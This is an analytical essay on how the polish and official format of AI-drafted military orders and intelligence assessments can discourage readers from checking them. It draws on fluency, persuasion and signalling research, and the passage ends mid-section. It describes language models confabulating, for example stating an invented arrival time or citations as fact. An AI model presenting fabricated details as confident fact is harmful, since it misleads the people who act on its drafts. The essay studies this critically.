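# Fluency, confident tone and official formatting: how the look of a military AI draft affects whether it is checked

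## What orders and intelligence reports look like, and how models draft them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies do much of their work through documents with a fixed form. In an operations order, a commander directs units to carry out an operation. A finished intelligence product is an assessment that an intelligence organisation writes, reviews and issues for decision-makers. Both take training to write, and until a few years ago trained people wrote almost every document that had the correct form. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now draft either one in minutes, with the right headings, numbering and vocabulary. A false statement in such a draft can look as polished as a true one, which might lead readers to believe it or to let it pass unchecked.

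### The operations order

The body of an operations order has five paragraphs, always in the same order. *Situation* describes the enemy, the terrain and weather, and the friendly units nearby. *Mission* states who will do what, when, where and why. *Execution* explains how, giving the commander's intent, each unit's tasks, and coordinating instructions such as routes and order of movement. *Sustainment*, which older manuals call service support, covers supply, transport and medical care. *Command and signal* gives the chain of command and the means of communication. The headings have several levels of subheadings. In Southern University's *Tac OPORD Outline*, a teaching aid, the entry on enemy forces has separate lines for identity, location, activity, strength and probable course of action.

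The U.S. Army's *FM 3-19.4*, an older manual for military police leaders, prescribes a security classification, a heading and an ending around this body. Under NATO's *Formats for Orders*, member states agree to use the same paragraph headings, system for designating days and hours, and ways of describing places on the ground. An officer who has never met the author can therefore find the route or the start time at once.

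Armies teach and test the skill of writing orders in the correct format. One training objective of the U.S. Marine Corps is to put information into a five-paragraph order "without error" and without looking anything up. A correctly formatted order has therefore been fair evidence that its author was trained.

A signed order has also been evidence of the procedure behind it. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) sets out seven planning steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, analyzing them by war-gaming, comparing them, approving one, and only then producing the order. *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the chapters on these steps and the order formats, but the steps remain in use. Three captains from a brigade staff that drafted orders with AI, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, insist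 that accepting risk and signing the order still belong to the commander. So a battalion officer who receives a signed order normally infers that the intelligence, fires and logistics sections each worked on their part, that somebody tested the plan against a thinking enemy, and that the commander chose it. Apart from the signature, almost none of this is visible on the page, and the officer infers it from how headquarters usually work.

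### The finished intelligence product

Readers of intelligence depend on others even more heavily. A planner, for example, cannot go and look at a missile site. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says that policymakers and planners delegate observation and interpretation because they cannot do either first-hand.

A typical assessment opens with its key judgments, the few conclusions that a busy reader must take away. The supporting argument follows, with terms of probability, descriptions of the sources, and classification markings that show who may read each part. (An "(U)" at the head of a paragraph, for instance, means that the paragraph is unclassified.)

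The United States adopted much of its format for intelligence reports in response to failure. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 war and proved wrong, was one of the estimates that stated confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which led to a formal set of standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (Belfer Center at Harvard, 2024). The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

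The directive contains nine tradecraft standards. An analytic product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgments;
3. separate the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternative explanations;
5. show its relevance to the customer and address implications;
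6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments have changed, or that they have not;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where that helps.

Analysts must express probability in words from a fixed scale of seven bands. They may use either of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
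| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scheme separates the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgment of it. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgment, including how much source material the analysts have and how good it is. An analyst might say with high confidence that a coup is "unlikely", or reach the same judgment from one doubtful source and hold it with low confidence. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

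A reader who sees these features infers that an analyst weighed the sources, considered rival explanations, and passed the draft to reviewers who knew the rules. This inference has some support, because agency heads must ensure that their products apply the standards and must run review programmes. But those programmes evaluate products periodically, so an outside reviewer may not have checked the sources of any given report. A draft can also appear to meet seven of the nine standards without being accurate, which is the eighth. Official reports have failed to meet the standards before. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products that it said had fallen short of tradecraft standards and of political independence. An advisory board had found them among hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade. The CIA did not attribute the problems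 to AI in its announcement.

Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, writes that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. Official formatting has served as a quick sign of how a report was produced. Unless an agency labels machine-made reports, the formatting no longer shows whether a person or a model drafted them.

### How a language model writes

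A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, sometimes a syllable or smaller (Clark, 2025, *The Dangers of Overreliance*). During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. To write, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process by itself checks the text against the world. The most likely continuation is usually true if the training text or the user's documents settle the point. Otherwise, the model still produces a continuation, and an invented detail of the expected kind may be more probable than an admission of ignorance. When a model states invented details as fact, this is confabulation, which many people call hallucination. Developers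 now reduce it by connecting models to search engines, calculators and document stores, and by training them to work through problems in steps, but these measures do not eliminate it.

In the best-known early case, a judge sanctioned two New York lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) recounts. A false statement can also come from a real document. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* (2026) reports that an AI tool drew on an outdated manual when Army writers were preparing a test on doctrine, and that the error came to light only because the user was an expert on the topic.

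A model can reproduce the format of an operations order more easily than it can get the facts right. The same headings recur in every order, so a model has many chances to learn them, and a user can also paste in a template. But a battalion's arrival time on a particular morning appears in only one set of notes. A draft can therefore have a nearly perfect layout and still get the one number that another unit depends on wrong.

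### Three cues, and two effects to keep apart

A cue is a feature of a text that readers use to judge it without examining its content. Three cues matter for model-written drafts:

- *Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read and take in, whatever its content.
- *Confident tone* is wording that states a claim flatly, without expressing doubt. A hedge, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", weakens it.
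- *Official form* is the fixed layout, numbering, markings and vocabulary of an institution's documents.

Fluency, a confident tone and official formatting often occur together, but they don't have to. An order full of abbreviations has official formatting and a confident tone but is hard for a civilian to read. An intelligence assessment may read smoothly and have all the official markings, yet hedge every judgment.

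Any of these cues could make a reader believe a statement more. It could also make the reader less likely to check the statement against its source, a calculation or an independent record. These effects are separate. A staff officer may fully believe a time in an order and still recalculate it because a headquarters rule requires someone to. Another may think the time looks odd but send the order without checking because it is due in ten minutes. An experiment in which people rate how true a sentence seems measures belief. To measure checking, the experimenter has to record whether people opened the source or redid the calculation.

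### An invented example: the 0515 arrival

The following example is invented. A planner's notes for a road move read:

A battalion leaves at 0400 to travel 42 km. The transport officer estimates a speed of 20 km/h but hasn't driven the road. At that speed, the trip would take 2.1 hours, or 2 hours 6 minutes, and the battalion would arrive at 0606.

The planner gives the notes to a language model and asks for the matching part of the order. The model returns:

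> 3.d.(2) 1st Battalion. Depart Assembly Area ELM at 0400 on Route BLUE. Arrive at Assembly Area OAK at 0515. Report arrival by radio.

The arrival time is 51 minutes too early. Covering 42 km between 0400 and 0515 means averaging 33.6 km/h, about two-thirds faster than the planning speed. An error of this size is realistic, since the captains at the Modern War Institute report time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. If a second unit plans to hand over its position at 0515, the battalion will still be about 17 km away.

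In the rewritten order, the paragraph number makes the sentence look like part of a larger, complete plan, and the imperative voice turns an estimate into an instruction. The notes already gave the time to the minute, but they also included the rough speed it was calculated from, which the order omits.

The paragraph also leaves out the transport officer and his admission that he had not driven the road. It omits the distance, the speed and the calculation, so a reader with only this paragraph cannot find the mistake. If the model had written 0606, the paragraph would otherwise have looked the same. To check the time, the reader needs the planner's notes, or a map and a reasonable speed for the convoy. Some orders attach a movement table with this information, which makes the check much easier.

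A tired captain could make the same mistake, and the format would hide it just as well. Orders deliberately leave out doubts and reasoning because the people carrying them out need to know what to do. The Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, teaches that "Orders contain facts. Plans contain assumptions." This rule is sound as long as someone tests the assumptions before the order states them as facts. When a model turns the plan into an order, it can introduce an error after the planner has done the calculation correctly, at the stage that looks most like clerical work.

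Unlike an order, an intelligence report written to the tradecraft standards should describe the source of the transport officer's guess and state his doubt as a level of confidence, which helps the reader judge it. But a model can write "moderate confidence, based on a single source" as easily as it writes a time, so somebody has to check that statement too.

### How far models now do this work

The United States has published the most about its plans. By January 2026 the Defense Department had opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first tool. That month it also released a strategy for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a summary of CNN's September 2026 reporting, adds that different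 parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. CNN was reporting on a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, written with a chatbot's help. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes it circulating across the military in spring 2026.

Army doctrine writers, whose manuals define the formats for orders and intelligence reports, have been told to start using approved AI tools immediately. Their director said in an Army release, reported by DefenseScoop, that humans would review every line for accuracy. Changes so far have been small, and in one case a writer kept only one sentence from three generated paragraphs.

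The CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report, but accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), which covered a speech on the agency's use of AI by its deputy director, Michael Ellis, on 9 April 2026, reported that this was the first time the agency had done so, in a year when it had more than 300 AI projects. Eight days later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said there had been no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". Defense One's account does not go that far. The accounts agree that AI generated the text, but it is less clear whether an analyst read it before release, which matters more to the question of checking. The 300 projects include data processing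 and translation, so their number does not show how much drafting AI does.

Over the next few years, Ellis plans to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analysis software to help write key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. He said analysts would still do the thinking. A tool that does all three would word the conclusions, edit them and then check its own text against the standards. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, does not intend to wait until the risks are gone. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that there is no risk-free approach to new technology.

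China is working on similar tools. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the private intelligence company Recorded Future, found patent applications in which the Chinese military describes using generative AI to produce reports from open sources. One application, filed by a state-owned defence institute in December 2024, proposes training a military model on several kinds of intelligence so that it can support every phase of intelligence work. Patent applications show what an institute has designed, which may differ from what its analysts use, but Recorded Future judges that the Chinese military and defence industry have probably already bought generative AI for open-source intelligence.

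## Why readers treat polish and form as signs of truth

Nobody can check every statement in a long order or intelligence report, so readers judge much of it by how it reads and looks. Psychologists have several explanations for why smooth prose and a familiar layout make a statement seem true, and economists have one for why these features used to be informative. The explanations lead to mostly the same predictions about what readers will believe, but to different ones about when a reader will open the source or redo the calculation.

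### Ease of reading as a learned cue

Readers usually cannot see whether a sentence is true, but they can feel how easy it is to read. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people use this ease to judge truth because they have learned that the two go together. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) trace the idea to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people use observable cues to judge things they cannot observe directly.

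If people learned to link ease of reading with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach trained people on statements known to be true or false, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw the true statements in strong colour contrast and the false ones in weak contrast, and another group saw the reverse. Both then judged obscure statements. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reports that the first group more often called the legible statements true, while the second more often called the hard-to-read ones true. The reversal also carried over to statements made easier by repetition instead of contrast, though later experiments did not reproduce that transfer.

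People can also learn how much to rely on ease of reading. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) had 88 students judge 56 obscure statements, with feedback after each answer. According to the feedback, legibility perfectly predicted truth for one group and did not predict it at all for the other. In the second half of the task, 58% of the first group's answers followed legibility, compared with 46% of the second group's (chance is 50%). In a follow-up experiment, students who had learned to rely on legibility kept doing so after the feedback stopped.

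These experiments give clearer evidence that people learn to rely on legibility than that they learn to stop, because in most of them the students for whom it was useless had hardly relied on it to begin with. The students also learned within seconds whether each answer was right, whereas an officer who misses a wrong time in an order may not find out for days, if ever.

The learned-cue account might also explain the effect of official form. Reber and Unkelbach list familiar structure as a source of fluency, along with repetition and legibility. In one experiment they cite, people studied letter strings built on hidden rules and were later faster to identify new strings that followed the same rules. An officer who has read hundreds of operations orders may read a new one easily for the same reason, whatever times and places it contains. But Reber and Unkelbach found little research on whether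 familiar structure makes statements seem truer.

### Five questions, answered by effort or by feel

In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) identifies five questions people ask when they judge a claim. A reader can answer each one with effort or by feel.

| Question | With effort | By feel |
|---|---|---|
| Do others believe it? | Consult surveys or ask people | Does it seem familiar? |
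| Does it fit what I know? | Compare it with other knowledge | Do I stumble over it? |
| Is it coherent? | Trace how the parts relate | Does it flow? |
| Is there much evidence? | Search records or memory | Does support come to mind easily? |
| Is the source credible? | Look up training and affiliation | Does the name seem familiar? |

Judging a claim by how easy it is to process often works, because familiar and coherent claims are easier to process. It fails when the ease has another cause, such as clear print, because people notice the ease but seldom its source. In one experiment that Schwarz reports, people watched a recorded discussion and then estimated what percentage of others shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%. The estimate rose to 72% when three speakers voiced it, and to 67% when one speaker voiced it three times. A false detail that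 several staff sections copy from one chatbot answer could seem widely accepted in the same way.

According to Schwarz, people turn to the effortful tests when something feels wrong, and otherwise "we are likely to nod along". He and a colleague warned people that some questions would be faulty, then asked them how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, but 88% of people missed the error when the question was in an easy-to-read font, and 52% missed it when the font was hard to read. This is only indirect evidence about checking, because noticing a false premise is different from looking something up.

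According to Schwarz, people stop relying on ease of reading once they attribute it to something irrelevant, such as the font, and they respond more to changes in ease than to a constant level. A smooth report should therefore gain more credit among clumsy reports than among other smooth ones. If models come to write nearly everything, their fluency may impress readers less.

### Persuasion when time is short

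Psychologists of persuasion described a similar division in the 1980s. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments. Others rely more on features such as the speaker's expertise. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people think about a message only until they feel confident enough for their purpose. An official letterhead could give readers that confidence before they examine any of the content.

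Staff officers are usually motivated to read an order carefully, since lives may depend on it, and are more likely to lack time. These dual-route theories predict that a conscientious reader will rely most on source and style when time is short, such as when the order is due in ten minutes.

A person can read a draft carefully without checking it. An officer could study the order with the 0515 arrival for an hour and still miss the error. Dual-route theories mostly concern how hard people think about a message and cover less about whether they consult anything outside it.

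### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which keep communication worthwhile despite the risk of error and deceit. Readers may therefore be less gullible than these accounts can make them seem. But Sperber and colleagues consider deceit the greater problem, since a speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly. Whether it is worthwhile to be vigilant about a speaker's competence depends, they say, on how much effort that takes and how reliable it is.

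This kind of vigilance is hard to apply to a model-written draft. The colleague who forwards it is usually honest and wants the operation to succeed, so the reader has no reason to suspect their motives. The risk is that the model was not competent to write the draft, and competence takes time to assess.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that ease of reading suppresses vigilance. If they are right, a reader who knows that models make mistakes may still become less vigilant when a paragraph reads well. Under Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance, that knowledge should have more influence on the reader, at least where checking takes little effort.

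### Deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine. Researchers who studied pilots and cockpit computers in the 1990s described two forms of it. People overlooked problems when the computer raised no alarm, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it.

Automation bias can occur without good prose, as when a navigation computer displays only a number. A well-written letter from a colleague cannot produce it, because the letter does not come from a machine. An officer who does not know that a model drafted an order may still trust the order because it is polished. Another officer may distrust chatbots in general but become less wary when a draft has numbered paragraphs.

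To separate the effect of polish from deference or aversion to machines, an experimenter could prepare rough and polished versions of the same paragraph. Half the readers of each version would be told that a captain wrote it, and half that a model did. Comparing responses to the two versions would show the effect of polish, while comparing responses by supposed author would show any deference or aversion to machines. An experiment that only compares readers who have a model's help with readers who have none cannot separate the two effects.

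### When it is reasonable to trust polish

Relying on a cue can be rational. Reber and Unkelbach borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable enough. They set the bar at being right more than half the time, and calculate the chance that an easily processed ("fluent") statement is true with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

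If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the fluency terms cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. On this argument, people may reasonably believe fluent statements as long as most of what they hear is true.

This defence of fluency as a cue is limited. If true and false statements are equally fluent, the reader learns nothing from fluency beyond the base rate. In Reber and Unkelbach's own illustration, 90% of fluent statements are true and people call 60% of them true, so their judgments are right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Someone who believed all of them would be right 90% of the time.

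A cue can distinguish true statements from false ones only if it is valid, meaning that it appears more often with the true ones. Reber and Unkelbach give a reason why fluency might be valid. The Great Pyramid has one true height, but countless false figures are possible, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any single false one.

The same theorem shows how polish could help a staff reader judge claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the claims in a headquarters' drafts are correct, and that human writers polish 90% of the correct claims but only 45% of the wrong ones, perhaps because people who rush the planning also rush the writing. Out of 100 claims, 72 are correct and polished, and 9 are wrong and polished. So 88.9% of the 81 polished claims are correct, compared with only 8 of the 19 unpolished ones.

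Now suppose a model writes the drafts with the same accuracy, but polishes correct and wrong claims equally. This is a fair simplification, since models' wording is often a poor guide to their accuracy. A polished claim is now 80% likely to be right, the same as any other.

Whether to check also depends on how long the check takes and how much work an undetected error would cause. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and always finds the error, while an undetected error adds 30 minutes of later work. Skipping the check then adds, on average, 30 minutes times the chance of error, so checking saves time when that chance is above 4 ÷ 30, or 13.3%.

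| Claim | Chance of error | Expected loss if unchecked | Cost of check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft, polished | 11.1% | 3.3 minutes | 4 minutes | skip |
| Human draft, unpolished | 57.9% | 17.4 minutes | 4 minutes | check |
| Model draft, polished | 20% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | check |

A reader who still relies on the old figure expects to lose 3.3 minutes by skipping the check on a model's polished claim. The check takes 4 minutes, so the reader skips it. But the true expected loss is 6 minutes. Over 100 such claims, a reader who skips every check can expect to lose 600 minutes, when checking them all would take 400.

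The old cue also saved time. With the human drafts, a reader could spend 76 minutes checking only the 19 unpolished claims and lose another 270 minutes to the 9 errors that remained, for a total of 346 minutes. Even a reader who adapts to the model immediately is 54 minutes worse off, because polish no longer shows which claims to check.

The advice would change with different numbers. If the model were right more than 86.7% of the time, skipping the check would again be better, even though the model's polish was unrelated to its accuracy. If an undetected error wasted two hours, checking the polished human claims would also be worthwhile. If a check found only half the errors, checking the model's claims would take more time than it saved.

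### Why polish carried information

Economists would explain the gap between 90% and 45% with signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in a 1973 study of job markets. A signal is informative if it takes good senders less effort to produce than bad ones. Suppose a writer would work for up to two hours to be believed. An officer who has done the planning can write a clear paragraph in one hour, while one who hasn't would need four hours to write one that reads equally well. Only the first officer has a reason to write it, so readers can infer from a clear paragraph that the planning was done. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

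If a model can produce the paragraph in a minute for either officer, both will use it, and readers can't tell the officers apart by how clearly the paragraph is written. This is called a pooling equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to prose in general. They argue that readers still trust fluent text as if it were hard to produce, and call this the "Fluency Trap".

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the signalling argument on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. Their sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, giving double weight to signs that the freelancer had tailored the proposal to the job.

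Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better helped a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Better proposals also predicted which hired freelancers would finish the job with a five-star rating in the earlier period, but not in the later one. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that freelancers spent longer on tended to score lower.

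Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates for that extreme case, since employers on the real site still gave proposals some weight.

The results apply only partly to staff work. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailored proposals but paid no statistically significant premium for the more general qualities, which included clear English and a professional tone. A freelancer could perfect one proposal and paste it into every application, much as an officer can copy an old order's layout. The military equivalent of tailoring is specific detail, such as timings and unit names, which used to suggest that someone had worked on this particular move. A model can now supply that detail too, and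 may have invented some of it.

Freelancers also write to win a contract, while staff officers mostly write so that other people can act. Galdin and Silbert expect language models to do harm when senders want to persuade, but think they may improve communication when senders want to inform. A planner who needs a battalion to arrive on time has a strong reason to state the right time. But the planner also wants the draft approved before the deadline, and polish helps it get approved even if the time is wrong.

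Employers on the site did adjust after the AI tool arrived. Before then, a proposal three points better had raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40%, and that advantage fell to about 10%. But the change was unusually easy for them to notice, because the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29. An officer usually receives one order, with no other version to compare it with. An employer who stops trusting proposals can also choose by price or reputation, while the officer has to check the order or act on it unchecked.

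### What each theory predicts about checking

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cue | Readers check polished text less until prompt feedback teaches them that polish is uninformative | Readers with plenty of feedback still check polished text less |
| Schwarz's criteria | Readers check when something feels wrong; smooth text matters less if they attribute the ease to a model | Readers check smooth and awkward text equally often, or telling them why it is smooth changes nothing |
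| Dual-route persuasion | Polish reduces checking mainly when time or motivation is short | The effect is just as large with ample time and high stakes |
| Epistemic vigilance | Readers check more once they have reason to doubt the writer, however good the prose | Readers who have caught a writer's errors still let the same writer's polished claims through |
| Automation bias | Readers check less when they think a machine produced the text, whatever its style | The supposed author makes no difference, or readers check machines more |
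| Costly signalling | Readers who know that polish has become cheap stop using it to decide what to check | Well-informed readers still use it |

Several of these predictions could be true at once. For example, a tired reader might rely on a learned cue at midnight, then catch a mistake the next morning and become more vigilant.

A low rate of checking would not by itself show that polish had misled anyone, because an error often harms someone other than the person who could have checked. In the worked example, suppose that the reader loses 10 of the 30 minutes and a unit further down the road loses the other 20. An officer who knows that one claim in five is wrong would then expect to lose 2 minutes by skipping a check on the model's claim and 4 by making it, and so could still save time by sending the order on. To isolate the effect of polish on checking, an experimenter has to vary the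 wording while keeping the error rate, deadline, stakes and supposed author the same.

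## Experiments on ease of reading and judged truth

To test whether ease of reading makes people believe a statement, an experimenter has to make the statement easier or harder to read without changing its claim. The simplest way is to change the print. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists contrast, handwriting and font among the things that affect how easily people take in a text, and clear sound and a familiar accent for speech. Most experiments on judged truth vary either the print or how often people have met the statement, and few vary the quality of the prose, which a language model improves.

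### The colour-contrast study

Most later work on print builds on an experiment that Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Sixteen named well-known cities and sixteen named obscure ones, and half of the statements about obscure cities were false. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students said whether each statement was true.

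Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the easier ones true more often than that. The difference was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) give it as d = 0.13 in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.13 means that a random score for an easier statement is higher than a random score for a harder one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

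Later results vary widely. Silva and colleagues cite one experiment on print style that found no overall effect and another on colour contrast that found a d of 0.51. The largest d values, above 1, come from people Unkelbach had first trained to connect contrast with truth or falsehood.

The most recent test, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), found no effect of print contrast on judged truth. In two online studies, one of them preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance), people read high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they judged those statements no truer. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, a 2025 paper, researchers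 have done little work on legibility and truth compared with the large literature on repetition.

### Rhyme and repetition

Rhyme is closer to prose style than colour is, because it changes the wording. In 2000 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh gave people sayings either in a rhyming form, such as "woes unite foes", or in a non-rhyming form with the same meaning, such as "woes unite enemies". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate, according to the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*. But nobody can look up whether woes unite enemies, so people may rely on sound more here than they would when judging an arrival time.

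Repetition is the best-studied way of making a statement easier to read. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read a list of trivia statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or days later, they judge the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones.

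Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of repetition's effect on judged truth in 2010, pooling 51 studies. They found a d of about 0.4 when they compared truth ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. A d of 0.5 means that a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 64% of the time.

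In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with null results were missing. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a significant result, which is more than would usually be expected if all results were reported. Ye and colleagues corrected for the missing studies by using the relation between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected effect was 0.37, which means a repeated statement would get a higher truth score than a new one about 60% of the time.

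*An overview of TED*, the web page of a database of studies that shared their raw data, puts the effect at 0.70. This is much larger, but it isn't corrected for missing studies and covers only publications with open data. The database is more useful for showing how much people differ. In its experiments with true-or-false answers, repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.8 for the average person. If individual differences follow a bell curve, the spread in the data implies that about one person in five shows no effect or the opposite effect.

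Ye and colleagues report that the effect persists even when people know the relevant facts and when experimenters pay them for accuracy. It is less reliable for extremely implausible claims. The 0515 arrival in the earlier example is not such a claim, because a 75-minute road move does not look absurd.

Repetition may also reduce how much evidence a person needs to accept a claim. In a diffusion model, a decision is a running tally of evidence that drifts towards "true" or "false" and ends when it reaches either limit. A person can favour "true" because the tally starts closer to that limit, and so needs less evidence to reach it, or because it drifts towards it faster. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) reports that people read repeated questions faster and started closer to "true". The drift was faster only when the analysis included the time people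 spent reading.

This matters for documents that are repetitive by design. Readers of an intelligence assessment meet every main claim at least twice, once in the key judgments and again in the argument. A model that turns the assessment into a summary and a set of slides repeats the claims twice more without adding evidence.

### Repetition against contrast

While most of these experiments change one kind of ease at a time, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) changed two at once in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. Participants first read 28 trivia statements, such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag." They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of the first set, such as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys." Half of each kind appeared in high contrast and the rest in low contrast.

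In the first experiment, with 264 people, one group rated how true each statement was and another rated how pretty it looked, both on six-point scales. In the second, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned which rating to give only after it disappeared. The table shows how many points each kind of ease added.

| Experiment | Rating | Repeated content | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
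| First | Truth | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| First | Beauty | no reliable effect | +1.00 |
| Second | Truth | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Second | Beauty | +0.16 | +1.28 |

The contrast was noticeable, since it moved the beauty ratings by a full point or more, but people gave it little weight when they judged truth. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish ease of seeing from ease of understanding, and use whichever seems relevant to the question.

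If they are right, the neat layout of a model's draft might affect how professional the document looks more than how far readers believe its claims. Clear wording would affect belief more, because it makes the meaning easier to take in. But Vogel and colleagues produced that kind of ease by repetition, and did not compare good sentences with clumsy ones. Their low-contrast text, with a contrast ratio below 1.5 to 1, was also far fainter than anything a headquarters would circulate. Their high-contrast text exceeded 4.5 to 1, a threshold they took from web accessibility guidelines.

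The paraphrase results are more troubling for staff work because people found a false detail more believable even when most of the words had changed. A reader who sees the detail in an email and again in an order might not recognise it as the same claim from the same source.

### Training people to distrust ease

Unkelbach's experiments, described earlier, taught people to treat legible print as a sign of falsehood. Silva and colleagues asked whether people could learn to treat repetition the same way. They gave 45 students 60 easy statements to judge, with feedback after each answer. Every false statement was a repeated one for one group and in high contrast for the other. The students then judged harder statements without feedback.

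The contrast group had learned the pattern and called 46% of the legible statements true, compared with 51% of the faint ones. The repetition group still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones, even after 60 rounds in which every repeated statement was false.

In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained people only on contrast and then varied contrast and repetition together. They analysed the answers of 47 students. Half of the statements were true, and the figures below are the share that students called true.

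| Training | Legible | Faint | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible statements are true | 58% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Legible statements are false | 62% | 69% | 74% | 57% |

The students who had learned to distrust legible print still trusted repeated statements, and trusted them more than the other group did. The training did not transfer from legibility to repetition, which qualifies Unkelbach's original result. Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot undo a lifetime in which repeated statements were usually true.

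Training of this kind would be the wrong remedy for model-written drafts in any case. In these experiments contrast predicted falsehood perfectly, so the students did better by reversing their old habit. Polish is a poor guide to whether a model's draft is true or false, so readers would have to learn to ignore it instead.

### Careful readers

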